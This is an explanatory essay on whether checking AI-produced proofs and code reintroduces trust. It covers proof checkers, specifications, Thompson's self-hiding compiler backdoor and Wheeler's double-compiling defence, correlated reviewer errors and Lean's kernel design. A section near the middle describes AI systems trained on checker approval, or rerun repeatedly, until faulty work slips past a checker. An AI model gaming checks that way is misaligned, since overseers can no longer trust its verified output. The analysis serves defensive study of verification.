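# Whether AI-Assisted Verification Reintroduces the Trust It Was Meant to Remove

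## What it means to check AI work, and what each kind of check trusts

AI-assisted verification is the use of computers to check work that AI systems have produced, such as mathematical proofs, programs and research papers. Some checks use small programs with fixed rules, such as a proof checker, which accepts or rejects a fully written-out formal proof. Others use an AI reviewer, a language model that reads the work and gives an opinion on it. People use both because there is more to check than they can read. But a checker is itself software, and an AI reviewer is much the same kind of software as the AI system that did the work. Anyone who relies on a check therefore still has to trust something, and what they have to trust varies a good deal between kinds of check.

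### More output than readers

Suppose, using invented figures, that a team of ten can carefully read 10,000 lines of code a day, and the AI agents they oversee write that many. The team reads everything. If output doubles every year and the team stays the same size, it reads half the code after one year, a quarter after two and about 3% after five. Even if the team adds five readers every year, after five years it reads only 35,000 of the 320,000 lines written each day, or about 11%. The unread lines go into use with whatever errors they contain.

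Naito (2026) generalizes this arithmetic in *Flow-by-Flow*. Let V be the number of items arriving in a period, L the reviewer time each needs, and C the reviewer time available. Proper review is possible only while V × L ≤ C. Beyond that point, the coverage ratio C/(VL) falls below one, and reviewers must either skip some items or read each one less thoroughly. If the load V × L grows at a compound rate while capacity grows linearly, the load eventually exceeds capacity, however much spare capacity there was at the start. With load growing at 30% a year and capacity otherwise fixed, doubling capacity delays the shortfall by ln 2 / ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years.

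Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis, and the growth rates are assumptions. But the strain is real. Naito cites a study of more than two million preprints, in which authors who adopted language models raised their output by 24% to 89%, depending on field and background. In 2026 the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two submissions a month.

A single piece of work can also be too long for a person to read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes a formal proof of the theorem, 13 million lines long, that a team of AI agents wrote in 11 days in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics for it beyond the one-line statement of the goal. At 1,000 lines a day (again an invented rate), one reader would need more than 35 years to finish it. Nobody has to read it all, because the agents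 wrote it in the language of Lean, a proof assistant whose built-in checker checked the whole proof.

By contrast, the C compiler described in Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* came with no proof that it compiles programs correctly. Sixteen agents wrote its 100,000 lines for about $20,000, and it can build the Linux operating system. Naito's model excludes work that a machine can check by formal rules, so the volume problem is worst for work like the compiler in its current form, and for most research papers.

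### Checking, trust and certificates

Checking a piece of work means comparing it with a standard, then accepting or rejecting it. A specification is a standard written in formal language that states exactly what a proof should prove or what a program should do. A checker is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. Soundness alone does not make a checker useful, since a checker that rejects everything is sound, but it matters more than completeness. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, describes a system in which AI agents write all the code and proofs, and requires only soundness. Rejecting a correct proof reduces coverage but does not let anything false through.

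Security engineers call a component trusted if its failure can break a guarantee, whether or not anyone has good reason to be confident in it. This differs from trust in the ordinary sense, which is a feeling of confidence, and from trustworthiness, which means deserving that confidence. The trusted base of an accepted result is everything that must be right for the result to be right. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, limits the *trusted computing base (TCB)* to the hardware, firmware and software that enforce a security policy. For checks on AI work, the trusted base must also include assumptions and people.

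In Philipp's system, the things that must be trusted include the kernel of a proof assistant (the small part that decides whether a proof is accepted), compilers, the programs that read input files, the code that prints verdicts, and the human review of the specifications. Even the routine parts matter. At one stage, a checker with its exit calls swapped still passed verification, even though it printed "verified" every time it rejected something. Philipp then extended the verification to cover that step.

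Machine checking is attractive because checking an answer can take far less work than finding it. A puzzle with 100 yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions has about 10^30 possible combinations, but anyone can test a proposed solution in one pass through the conditions. If a solver answers that no solution exists, there is no proposed solution to test. The solver can then supply a certificate, which is extra data that makes the answer easier to check than it was to find.

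Philipp gives a tiny example with two unknowns, x and y, and four conditions:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The certificate has two steps. If x is false, condition 1 forces y to be true, which breaks condition 2, so x must be true. But then condition 3 forces y to be true, which breaks condition 4, so no assignment works. Because the certificate lists the conditions to use at each step, a program that checks it doesn't have to search and can be very simple.

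McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) argued in *Certifying Algorithms* that only programs that supply certificates are satisfactory for complex tasks. They added that the user should be able to understand why the certificate proves the answer.

Some certificates are so long that checking them also takes a lot of work, and nobody knows what a certificate would look like for the claim that a research paper's evidence supports its conclusion. Checking can also be hard even when it is easier than finding. Mathematicians looked for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for over 350 years. When Andrew Wiles presented one in 1993, it took two months of intensive checking before a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, and Wiles needed about a year to repair it.

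### Four ways to check a sorting routine

Suppose that an AI system writes a routine to put a list of numbers in ascending order. Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of an online textbook, has a short one. It takes the first number off the list, sorts the rest by the same method, and then inserts the number in front of the first element that is at least as large. The specification for a routine f takes one line. For every list a,

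$$\text{Permutation}(a, f(a)) \wedge \text{sorted}(f(a)).$$

The specification for sorting requires the output to be in order and to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Both conditions are necessary, because a routine that always returns an empty list would pass if only the order were checked, and one that returns its input unchanged would pass if only the contents were checked.

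There are at least four ways to check the routine, and each leaves something different to trust.

| Check | What acceptance tells the user | What must still be right |
|---|---|---|
| A person reads the code | A reader found no error | The reader's skill, attention and honesty; the compiler and the hardware |
| An AI reviewer reads the code | A model reported no error | The model's judgment on this code; the instructions it received; the compiler and the hardware |
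| A proof checker accepts a proof that the routine sorts | The routine meets the specification on every input | The kernel and the axioms; the specification; the match between the program in the proof and the one in use; the compiler and the hardware |
| A succinct proof shows that the routine ran as stated | The stated program gave this output on this input | The cryptographic assumptions; the program that checks the proof, and the machine it runs on; the identity of the stated program; separately, that the routine sorts at all |

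A human reader needs no written specification, because every programmer knows what sorting is. The reader may also notice faults that nobody thought to ask about, such as this method becoming very slow on long lists, which the specification doesn't cover. The weakness of this check is that a reader's attention can lapse. De Moura (2026) points out in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used OpenSSL encryption library, survived two years of code review. De Moura created Lean and so has a stake in the argument, but the example is fair.

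An AI reviewer can read as much code as its owner will pay for, which eases the volume problem. But its approval comes without a certificate, like a solver's bare "no solution exists". The user can measure how often the model is right on other code and hope that it is as accurate on this code. If the same model wrote the routine, or one with similar training, the two may have correlated errors, meaning that they tend to go wrong on the same items. The review is then worth less than its measured accuracy suggests. Naito objects to using AI to verify AI because a probabilistic verifier itself needs verification. That is true, but it is not enough to dismiss AI review, since human readers are fallible too and a fallible check can still catch many errors.

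With a proof checker, the AI system has to write a formal proof alongside the routine, and the checker tests each step by fixed rules. The proof covers every possible list, and it doesn't matter who or what wrote it, so De Moura puts the AI outside the trust boundary. But the boundary still contains more than the checker's kernel. McConnell and colleagues noted that, strictly speaking, proving a program correct also requires verifying the compiler, the operating system and the processor.

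For a long time, such proofs were rare because they took so much work to write. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, whose 8,700 lines of C needed 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years of work. AI systems that write proofs reduce this work, which explains much of the present interest in proof checkers.

A succinct proof is a short cryptographic proof that a stated computation was carried out correctly, and a customer can check it much faster than they could rerun the computation. Suppose a company sorts the list on its own servers and sends back the result with such a proof. The customer no longer has to trust the company or its hardware, which no proof about the source code could achieve. (The technique makes more sense for long computations than for sorting.) But if the routine has a bug that drops repeated numbers, the succinct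 proof will still be valid for a list with numbers missing. It shows only that the program ran, so a careful customer might well also want the formal proof that the program sorts.

### How trust can come back

The most obvious risk is that the checker is wrong. A soundness bug lets a checker accept a false statement. If the kernel has such a bug, it could accept a proof that a routine sorts a list of numbers when the routine actually loses some of them. Philipp reports soundness defects in three proof checkers and five solvers.

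A checker can also work perfectly but check the wrong property. Suppose the sorting specification requires only that every number in the input appear in the output and vice versa, because its author forgot to count repeats. A routine that turns 1, 1, 2 into 1, 2 would then pass with a valid proof. Such a specification is a misformalization, a formal statement that does not mean what its author or reader thinks it means.

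Cook, in *Automation and Validation*, thinks people are far more likely to prove the wrong thing than the theorem prover is to fail, though this is one practitioner's judgment and not a count of cases. While working for Amazon's drone program, Cook looked into formally verified collision-avoidance software. Its guarantee covered objects flying at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude, and Cook remarks that nobody would need collision avoidance under those conditions. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports something similar in security software that AI agents wrote and proved, where some defects were caught only by tests, trials against other systems and human review of specifications.

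This matters because many people hope to solve the volume problem through the specification. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) proposes that engineers concentrate on a formal specification of perhaps 25 lines and leave the code to the proof kernel. Reading 25 lines takes little time, but it is harder to tell whether they specify the right thing.

Even when the checker is sound and the specification is right, trust can return in a third way if the people who rely on them can no longer judge either. De Moura warns that engineers are losing their understanding of what their systems do, and quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy saying that he accepts every change an AI proposes without reading it. Approval then becomes rubber-stamping, because the person signs off without looking closely enough to notice an error.

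In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) describes a division of labor close to the extreme. Over five weeks, one person directed a group of AI agents that produced everything from application code to a chip design submitted for manufacture, and no human reviewed any proof. Hickey notes that the proof checker cannot settle whether the specification is what the human wants or whether the reader understands what was proved. To help the reader, the agents restate each result in simpler terms, and the kernel checks that the original statement implies the restatement, so the restatement may be weaker than the theorem but never stronger. This is clever, but Hickey is a specialist in formal methods, and the case does not show how well a less practiced reader would understand the results.

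Mathematicians have faced the same difficulty with the Fermat proof. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the holder of a five-year grant to formalize the theorem said we learn nothing about mathematics from the finished proof. Anthropic itself wrote that a formal proof should not replace an exposition that people can understand.

All four checks on the sorting routine still require trusting something. Their value depends on whether that thing is smaller, easier to examine and less likely to fail than the AI system that wrote the routine, and whether this remains true once AI systems also write the checkers, the specifications and the summaries that people read.

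## The argument that every chain of checks ends in something trusted

A proof checker may contain an error, so its users need a reason to believe its verdicts. A second program could check the first, but then they need a reason to believe the second program, and so on. Philosophers call this a regress, and they have known since antiquity that a chain of reasons must either stop at something that has no further support, loop back on itself, or continue forever. The same is true of a chain of checks on software or proofs.

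### Stopping, looping and going on

Most verified software relies on something trusted without proof. For a mathematical proof, this is the axioms and the rules of inference. For the program that checks the proof, it is usually the kernel's code, together with the compiler and the processor. People may have good reasons, short of proof, to trust the kernel, such as having read it closely or used it for years without trouble.

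A chain of checks can easily become circular by accident. Suppose someone writes a formal proof that a checker is sound and runs the proof through the same checker. The checker will accept the proof whether it is sound or has a bug that makes it accept everything, so its acceptance gives no evidence about whether it has that bug.

Agreement between checkers is stronger evidence when they have little in common. If two teams that never met write checkers from the same published rules, and the two programs give the same results on 10,000 proofs, some of them deliberately faulty, the most likely explanation is that both are mostly right. But if both teams copied a mistake from the same textbook, both checkers would contain it, and comparing their results would not reveal it.

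Nobody can complete an endless chain of checks, because every check takes time and effort. But a chain can stay open, so that anyone may add another check later, as in much of science. An open chain is little help to someone who has to act today, since nobody has yet checked the latest check, but errors may eventually be found.

### Proofs that people read and proofs that they don't

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that mathematics relies on an open chain of checks. A mathematician explains a new proof to colleagues, writes it up if they find it plausible, and sends it to referees. Readers then restate the result in their own terms, generalize it and use it in other work. Confidence grows along the way, and errors come to light through other mathematicians, not through formal logic. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof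 that four colors are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw in it eleven years later. In topology, an American and a Japanese group announced contradictory results and exchanged proofs, but neither could find the other's mistake. The Japanese group went back to its proof only after a third group had supported the Americans.

The three authors thought that program verification could never work like this. They imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line verification with the message "VERIFIED". Nobody would read the 20,000 lines, so no community could correct them, and the programmer would have to accept them on blind faith. They also warned of a "Titanic effect", in which designers who believe a system cannot fail remove its safeguards, so that when it does fail, it fails massively. Their example was the programming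 language Euclid, whose designers made no special provision for run-time errors because they expected every program to be verified.

De Millo and colleagues did not expect this future to arrive. They wrote that any real program is imperfect, so the message would always be "NOT VERIFIED". The verified operating-system core seL4 and the 13-million-line Fermat proof show that this forecast was wrong. It failed partly because they assumed that a verification is worthless unless people can read it. With a proof checker, people need to read only the checker and the statement it checked, and many people have a reason to study the checker because it handles every proof. De Millo and colleagues came close to this idea when they recommended building general structures whose instances become more reliable as the general structure does. They had in mind structures such as widely used algorithms, but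 the description also fits a proof kernel fairly well.

Another of their objections has held up much better. What people want from a program is informal and the program is formal, so somebody has to make an informal step from one to the other, and a proof checker cannot check that step. Commenting on his 1979 reply, *Letter to the Editor*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport credited the paper with excellent observations but thought that it reached wrong conclusions about verification. He complained that it contrasted sensible engineering with a view that only the most naive supporters of verification held. Computational Complexity's *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper* (2021) describes an online event at which De Millo and Lipton both still agreed with the paper, as did the moderator.

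### Programs and the machines that run them

The philosopher James Fetzer objected to verification for a different reason. In *Program verification* (1988), he distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which cause physical machines to do things. He argued that a proof can establish facts about an algorithm but cannot guarantee what a machine will do. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

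*Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), an angry letter from ten researchers, responded to Fetzer's claim by protesting that verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. But some supporters of verification had spoken in sweeping terms. *Can Programs Be Verified?* (Rapaport, 2012) quotes Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, as saying that after mathematicians had established the correctness of a program, its compiler and the computer's hardware, only the reliability of the electronics would limit confidence in the program's results. By making an exception for the electronics, Hoare conceded most of Fetzer's point.

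Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, replies that the argument works only against someone who wants proof to replace testing, and the people who maintain verified systems don't want that. Gerwin Klein told Paulson that his colleagues on seL4 still test code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations that the proof doesn't cover, timing, how the kernel works with other software, and whether its interface does what its designers intended. But testing can't replace proof either. A driver can judge from a short trip how a car will handle a steep hill, but software, Paulson writes, can run well and still fail disastrously under one exact, seemingly trivial condition.

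Fetzer's distinction is sound, but his conclusion is too strong. A proof about a program shows that the program will meet its specification if the machine carries out instructions as the model describes. Only experience with machines can support that condition. The same applies to running a proof checker. When Lean accepted the Fermat proof, people observed a computer reporting that it had done so. Running the check again on a different kind of processor makes a random hardware fault a very unlikely explanation, but this is still ordinary scientific evidence.

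### A compiler that hides its own corruption

Fetzer's argument concerns machines that might fail by accident. Four years earlier, in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, had described a failure that someone causes deliberately. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into an executable, which the machine runs. Thompson showed that reading the source code may reveal nothing about what the executable does.

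He began with a harmless example. Suppose a programmer wants the C compiler, which is itself written in C, to recognize a new symbol for the vertical tab character. The programmer writes the character's code, 11, into the compiler's source and compiles it. The programmer can then replace the 11 in the source with the symbol itself, because the executable contains the number and passes it on to every later version.

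Thompson then used the same trick for an attack. He changed the compiler so that when it compiled Unix's login program, the result would also accept a password known to him. Anyone reading the compiler's source would notice this, so he added self-copying code. When the compiler compiled its own source, this code would insert both itself and the login change into the new executable. After compiling this source once and installing the result, he could delete the attack from the source. Neither the compiler's source nor the login program's would then show any trace of it, but recompiling them would put the attack back each time.

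Thompson concluded that people can't trust code they did not entirely create themselves. He said he could have attacked any program that handles other programs, or a processor's microcode, and that the lower the level, the harder the attack would be to find. A proof checker is as exposed as a login program, because a corrupted compiler could turn the checker's flawless source code into an executable that accepts one chosen false theorem.

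### Using one compiler to check another

An obvious test is to have the compiler compile its own source and see whether the same executable comes out. A corrupted compiler passes, because this is a loop. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, breaks the loop with a second compiler. Let A be the executable of the suspect compiler, s its source code and T a compiler of separate origin. Let c(s, X) be the executable that compiler X produces from s. In the simplest case, where A is supposed to be the result of s compiling itself, the tester takes four steps:

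1. Compile s with A, and confirm that the result is A. This catches wrong settings and missing files, though not an attack.
2. Compile s with T. The result, c(s, T), will contain different machine code from A, but should behave as s specifies.
3. Compile s again, using c(s, T) as the compiler.
4. Compare the final result with A, bit for bit.

If A contains nothing that is missing from s, then

$$c(s,\, c(s, T)) = A.$$

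This works because c(s, T) and an A without hidden code are translations of the same program. They may run at different speeds, but they must produce the same output from the same input. Steps 2 and 3 never run A, so A cannot insert anything into the result, and any hidden code in A shows up as a difference in step 4.

Wheeler tried the method on a small Lisp compiler and a corrupted version of it. The corrupted version compiled an ordinary factorial program exactly as the original did, but it tampered with the output when it compiled a login program or the compiler's own source. Double-compiling reproduced the original executable exactly and exposed the corrupted one. The method also worked on GCC, a large compiler used in industry.

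The method still depends on several assumptions. T must interpret the language as s requires, and the compiler that s describes must always give the same output for the same input. Most importantly, the tester must assume that T, the computers involved and the comparison program do not carry the same attack. They may be slow, or malicious in other ways, as long as this doesn't affect the result. A match shows only that the source and the executable correspond, so someone still has to read the source for malicious code. Wheeler formally proved that a match implies this correspondence under such assumptions, but he described passing the test in practice as more like a legal proof than a mathematical one.

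Wheeler argues that using T for everything would merely move the attack, since everyone would then have to protect T perfectly. When T serves as a check on A, an attacker has to corrupt both in exactly matching ways, without knowing which compiler the tester will choose. The tester can repeat the test with more compilers, or write one and keep it secret. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had found in an experiment that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, but Wheeler points out that a self-copying attack is very unlikely to arise twice by accident. Double-compiling doesn't end the regress, but it replaces trust in a single compiler with trust that nobody has corrupted several compilers in the same way, which is much easier to believe.

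### Whether it is enough for trust to shrink

A common reply to the regress is that reducing what we have to trust is enough, since trusting a short kernel is better than trusting millions of lines of proof. This is mostly right, but shrinking the trusted base also concentrates the risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that people check 1,000 proofs by hand and each proof has a 1% chance of being wrong, so about ten are wrong. Now suppose that a proof checker accepts all 1,000, and has a 0.1% chance of a bug so serious that its verdicts are worthless. The average number of proofs without support falls from ten to one. However, there is now a 99.9% chance that every proof is fine and a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 lose their support at once, although many of them might still be correct. That is a good trade-off for most purposes, provided that people don't become so confident in the checker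 that they remove their other safeguards, which is known as the Titanic effect.

The trusted base may also shrink less than it seems to. Thompson's attack shows that a short kernel can depend on a long compiler. De Millo and colleagues noted that specifications for practical software often approach the size of the system itself, and that the payroll of the French national railroad involved more than 3,000 pay rates.

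Small size helps mainly because people can read the whole component. Public rules let strangers write a second checker and compare results, as Wheeler does with compilers. A long history also helps, but mainly if capable people have spent that time trying to break the component, because code that anyone can read can still contain a bug like Heartbleed.

It also matters whether a failure leaves noticeable signs. In an earlier paper, *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler writes that Thompson tried his attack on another group at Bell Labs and that nobody ever detected it. But in personal notes, *Trusting Trust*, thaliaarchi writes that a mistake in the hidden code made the compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself, and that someone noticed. If the notes are right, the attacker's mistake exposed the attack. Double-compiling is better because any hidden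 change produces a mismatch, however careful the attacker was.

### What a second checker adds

Human and AI reviewers catch some faulty items and miss others, so it seems natural to use two of them. The chance that both miss a faulty item is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first misses}).$$

Suppose two checkers each miss 1% of faulty items. If their errors are independent, the second misses 1% of what the first misses, and together they miss 0.01%. But if the second misses 30% of what the first misses, perhaps because some faults are hard for both to see, together they miss 0.3%. Out of 100,000 faulty items, 300 then get through instead of 10.

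Testing each checker separately would not reveal the difference, because each still misses 1,000 of the 100,000. The tester has to count how many items the checkers miss in common. Adding more checkers of the same type may not help much. If 0.2% of faulty items fool every checker of that type, adding more cannot bring the joint miss rate below 0.2%. Researchers have measured how strongly the errors of AI models correlate.

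### Searching for a flaw that passes

So far the faulty items have been ordinary mistakes, made without regard to the checker. The arithmetic changes when someone keeps trying until a faulty item gets through. If each try has a probability p of passing and the tries are independent, the probability that at least one of n tries passes is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If p is 1 in 10,000, the joint miss rate of the two independent checkers, 10,000 tries have about a 63% chance of at least one success, and about 46,000 tries have a 99% chance. At the correlated checkers' miss rate of 0.3%, 10,000 tries are practically certain to produce a success, and about 230 are enough for an even chance. Keeping the risk from 10,000 tries down to 1% would require a miss rate of about one in a million.

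Testing gives little warning of this. A checker that misses one faulty item in 10,000 has a 37% chance of catching every item in a test of 10,000 faulty ones. Its owners might then reasonably conclude that it is excellent, which would be true for ordinary mistakes.

Suppose this checker accepts all correct work, and two producers submit work to it. The first submits each piece of work once and is correct 95% of the time, so only about one in 190,000 of its accepted items is faulty. The second cannot do the task at all but submits different faulty attempts until one passes, so all of its accepted items are faulty. A user who sees only "accepted" cannot tell the two producers apart. Knowing how many attempts each one made would help.

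The second producer need not intend to deceive anyone. An operator who runs an honest but incapable model 10,000 times and keeps whatever passes creates the same situation. Training can also create it by rewarding an AI system whenever a checker approves its work, since each faulty output that passes makes similar outputs more likely. The tries are then no longer independent, and the system may find a weakness much faster than the formula suggests because it can build on partial successes.

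A sound proof checker will never accept a false proof, no matter how many are tried. But if a checker has a soundness bug, its record on ordinary proofs may be a poor measure of the danger. Mathematicians might never write the strange proof that triggers the bug, but a system that searches for anything the checker accepts might well find it.

De Millo and colleagues raised a similar worry in 1979, arguing that a check loses its value when programmers revise a program after each failure until it passes, because the program and the specification are then no longer independent. This goes too far if the checker is sound, because a program that passes then meets its specification, however many attempts it took. The worry is justified if the specification was changed to suit the program, or if the checker can make mistakes.

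One defense is to keep a separate check out of the producer's reach, much as Wheeler suggests keeping a compiler secret. A producer that has adapted to one checker's weaknesses may still fail a check that played no part in its training or selection. This stops working if developers retrain or select the producer until it passes the second check too, because it may then have adapted to that check's weaknesses as well.

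## How a small proof checker works

A proof assistant lets people and AI systems search for a proof in any way they like, because the kernel checks the result. In Lean, authors usually write tactics, which are commands such as "simplify this" or "try induction". A tactic may run thousands of lines of search code or call a language model, but it has to produce a proof that the kernel can check. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that nobody has to trust this automation, because the kernel will reject an invalid proof.

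### Two ways to give the kernel the final say

Robin Milner introduced one design in the 1970s, in a proof assistant called LCF. In an LCF-style system, a theorem is a value of a special data type, and only a few functions, which carry out the rules of logic, can create such values. The programming language enforces this restriction. To prove that A and B implies B and A, a user's program might call five functions in turn (∧ means "and", and any assumptions stand to the left of ⊢):

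1. Assume A ∧ B, which gives the theorem A ∧ B ⊢ A ∧ B.
2. Take the right half: A ∧ B ⊢ B.
3. Take the left half: A ∧ B ⊢ A.
4. Join the two halves in the new order: A ∧ B ⊢ B ∧ A.
5. Turn the assumption into a condition: ⊢ A ∧ B → B ∧ A.

The user's program chose which calls to make, but it could create a theorem only through those calls. Paulson notes in *Computational Logic* (2017) that users' code therefore does not compromise correctness. Once a theorem exists, the system can discard the steps that led to it, which saves a lot of memory. HOL Light and Isabelle both follow this design.

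The other design takes its name from the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn. Here the search writes out the entire proof as data, called a proof term, and a separate program checks it afterwards. Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) work this way. Anyone can write a term and claim that it proves a false statement, but the system doesn't treat it as a proof unless the checker accepts it. Other people can store the term and check it again years later with a different program.

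Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes a checker for elementary arithmetic, written for teaching, that takes 234 lines of Python. Even a checker this small can contain mistakes. For example, a proof might replace x in the formula "for every y, x = y" with an outside variable also named y. A checker that ignores the name clash would produce "for every y, y = y", which is always true but means something else. The developers also had to guard against Python objects that redefine equality and so appear equal to any formula. In a sister project, an audit found that the program could report a finished proof when it had none, because it relied on the search code's own report of success.

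### Checking one proof step by step

Programmers use types to classify values. For example, 3 has the type "natural number". In Lean, a statement is also a type, and its proofs are the values of that type. A proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. To check a proof, the kernel computes the type of the proof term and compares it with the statement the author claims to have proved.

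Suppose the claim is that for all statements A and B, A ∧ B → B ∧ A. Here is a proof term for it:

$$\text{fun}\ (A\ B : \text{Prop})\ (h : A \wedge B) \Rightarrow \text{intro}\ B\ A\ (\text{right}\ A\ B\ h)\ (\text{left}\ A\ B\ h)$$

Prop is the type of all statements, and h stands for any proof of A ∧ B. The term uses three functions whose types the kernel already has on record. For all statements P and Q,

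- left P Q has the type P ∧ Q → P,
- right P Q has the type P ∧ Q → Q,
- intro P Q has the type P → Q → P ∧ Q, so it takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns a proof of both.

*Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checkers, sets out the kernel's rules. The most important one concerns applying a function to an argument. The kernel finds the type that the function requires, finds the type that the argument has, and stops with an error if they differ. For this term, it proceeds as follows:

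1. It confirms that the claim is a well-formed statement with no undefined variables.
2. It confirms that Prop is a type, and treats A and B as variables of that type.
3. It confirms that A ∧ B is a statement, and treats h as a variable of type A ∧ B.
4. It looks up intro and puts B for P and A for Q. The type of intro B A is B → A → B ∧ A, so the next argument must be a proof of B.
5. It examines right A B h. The type of right A B is A ∧ B → B, and h has the required type A ∧ B, so the result has type B. This matches, and leaves A → B ∧ A.
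6. It examines left A B h, which has type A by the same reasoning. This matches too, and leaves B ∧ A.
7. It puts the variables back. The type of the whole term is: for all statements A and B, A ∧ B → B ∧ A.
8. It compares this type with the claim, finds them identical and accepts the proof.

Suppose the author forgot to swap the halves and wrote intro B A (left A B h) (right A B h). Step 5 requires a proof of B, but left A B h is a proof of A. Since A and B are different variables, the kernel rejects the term. If the author had written intro A B (left A B h) (right A B h), the kernel would accept every application, because this is a valid proof that A ∧ B implies A ∧ B. It would reject the term only at step 8, because that is not the claim.

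Comparing types is often harder than in this example. If one type contains 2 + 2 where the other contains 4, the kernel has to calculate the sum before it can determine that the types match. Much of the code in a real kernel does these calculations or makes them faster.

### What full-size kernels add

Mathematicians and programmers often need new types, such as lists and trees. In Lean, they define an inductive type by listing the ways to build its values. A natural number, for instance, is either zero or the successor of another natural number. According to Lean's *Inductive Types*, each new definition extends the logic itself rather than encoding the new type in terms of existing ones. The kernel must therefore reject any definition that would introduce a contradiction.

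Lean's kernel doesn't let a type's definition include a function that takes values of that same type as input, because such a type could be used to prove a contradiction. Suppose each value of a type T contained a function that turns any value of T into a proof of a contradiction. Applying the function inside a value t to t itself would then prove a contradiction. Since this works for every t, it defines a function g that turns any value of T into a proof of a contradiction. We could use g to build a value of T, and applying g to that value would prove a contradiction with no assumptions.

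Other definitions are harmless but awkward to check, such as a tree whose nodes hold lists of trees. For these nested types, the kernel rewrites the definition as a group of simpler ones, checks them, and translates the results back. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, calls this "hairy bookkeeping", though he considers the theory behind it plausible. A missing check in this part of the kernel let it accept a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*.

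Lean also places each type in a numbered universe that belongs to the next one up, because a relative of Russell's paradox would follow if the type of all types belonged to itself. Definitions can use variables for these numbers, so the kernel must check whether one level is at most another for all values of the variables. A function type normally goes into the larger of the levels of its input and output types, but if its result is a proof of a statement, it goes into the bottom level. A mistake in these comparisons could make the paradox possible again.

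Arithmetic needs extra code for speed. Lean defines 1,000,000 as the result of applying the successor function to zero a million times, but its kernel stores the number in ordinary binary and passes sums and products to a software library for large integers. That library becomes part of the trusted base, and its results must agree with Lean's definitions even in unusual cases. For example, 3 − 5 is 0 in Lean's natural numbers.

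Kernels also save time by remembering earlier results. *Type Checking in Lean 4* calls remembering failed comparisons critical for performance. But a result about an expression may hold only for what its variables stood for at the time, so reusing it when they stand for something else could make the kernel accept something false.

Lean Kernel Arena, a site that runs dozens of Lean checkers on shared tests, has 97 invalid proofs that a correct checker should reject. Several target these additions, including "nat-lit-add-bad", "level-imax-leq", "nested-name-capture" and "open-term-cache-context".

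### The dispute over kernel size

The kernel of HOL Light is about 500 lines long. Metamath proofs consist almost entirely of substituting expressions for variables, so programmers have written complete checkers for them in a few hundred lines. Lean's kernel is far larger. In the discussion *Trusted codebase size* (Dvořák, 2025), Floris van Doorn tentatively put it at about 20,000 lines, and two external checkers for Lean at 6,000 to 8,000 lines each. Rocq's kernel, which also has built-in inductive types and runs programs, is much closer in size to Lean's than to HOL Light's. These counts are rough, because the languages differ and people draw the kernel's boundary in different places.

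Lean's website advertises a "minimal trusted kernel". Van Doorn's understanding was that nobody had set out to make it as small as possible. Paulson (2026) argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that Lean and Rocq build much into their kernels that they could derive. Paulson helped to create Isabelle, a rival system, but his argument doesn't depend on that.

In Isabelle, the code for inductive definitions lies outside the kernel. To define the even numbers, for example, this code starts with an operation on sets that adds 0, and adds n + 2 for every n already in the set. Rather than assuming that there is a smallest set this operation leaves unchanged, it proves that there is one and defines the even numbers as that set. If the code has a bug, the proof fails and the user gets no definition, but the logic stays consistent. Recursive functions take more work to define.

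Paulson also thinks that proof terms are a burden. They take up memory, and he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days after he made this complaint, however, de Moura reported that an external checker named nanoda caught all of a further batch of bugs in Lean's kernel.

De Moura argues for proof terms because they let the kernel reject bad input on its own, in a separate process. The kernel needs this isolation because an attacker can bypass Lean's user-facing software by writing stored proof files directly or altering memory. This is a good reason to keep proof terms, but it doesn't explain why inductive types belong in the kernel.

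Some kernels build in recursion mainly for computation. Such a kernel can run a recursive function itself, so a proof can have it compute both sides of an equation and compare the results. In a system that derives recursion, the proof must apply a theorem for each step of the calculation. Georges Gonthier's proof of the four-color theorem in Coq relied on the kernel to run a program over hundreds of map configurations. Users of Lean and Rocq also like to write programs in the same language as their proofs.

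A compromise may be possible. In *Inductive constructions*, Johnson (2022) reported rebuilding every inductive type in Lean's core library from three of them, and asked why the kernel handled inductive types at all. In August 2026 Breitner released a tool that can construct any inductive type in Lean from five basic ones and prove the rules for computing with it. Lean's developers are now simplifying the kernel, and de Moura (2026) writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that they are also working on even simpler kernels. Paulson seems right that the kernel is larger than necessary, but proofs now run to millions of lines, so Lean can't give up much speed to make it smaller.

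### Four levels of checking in Lean

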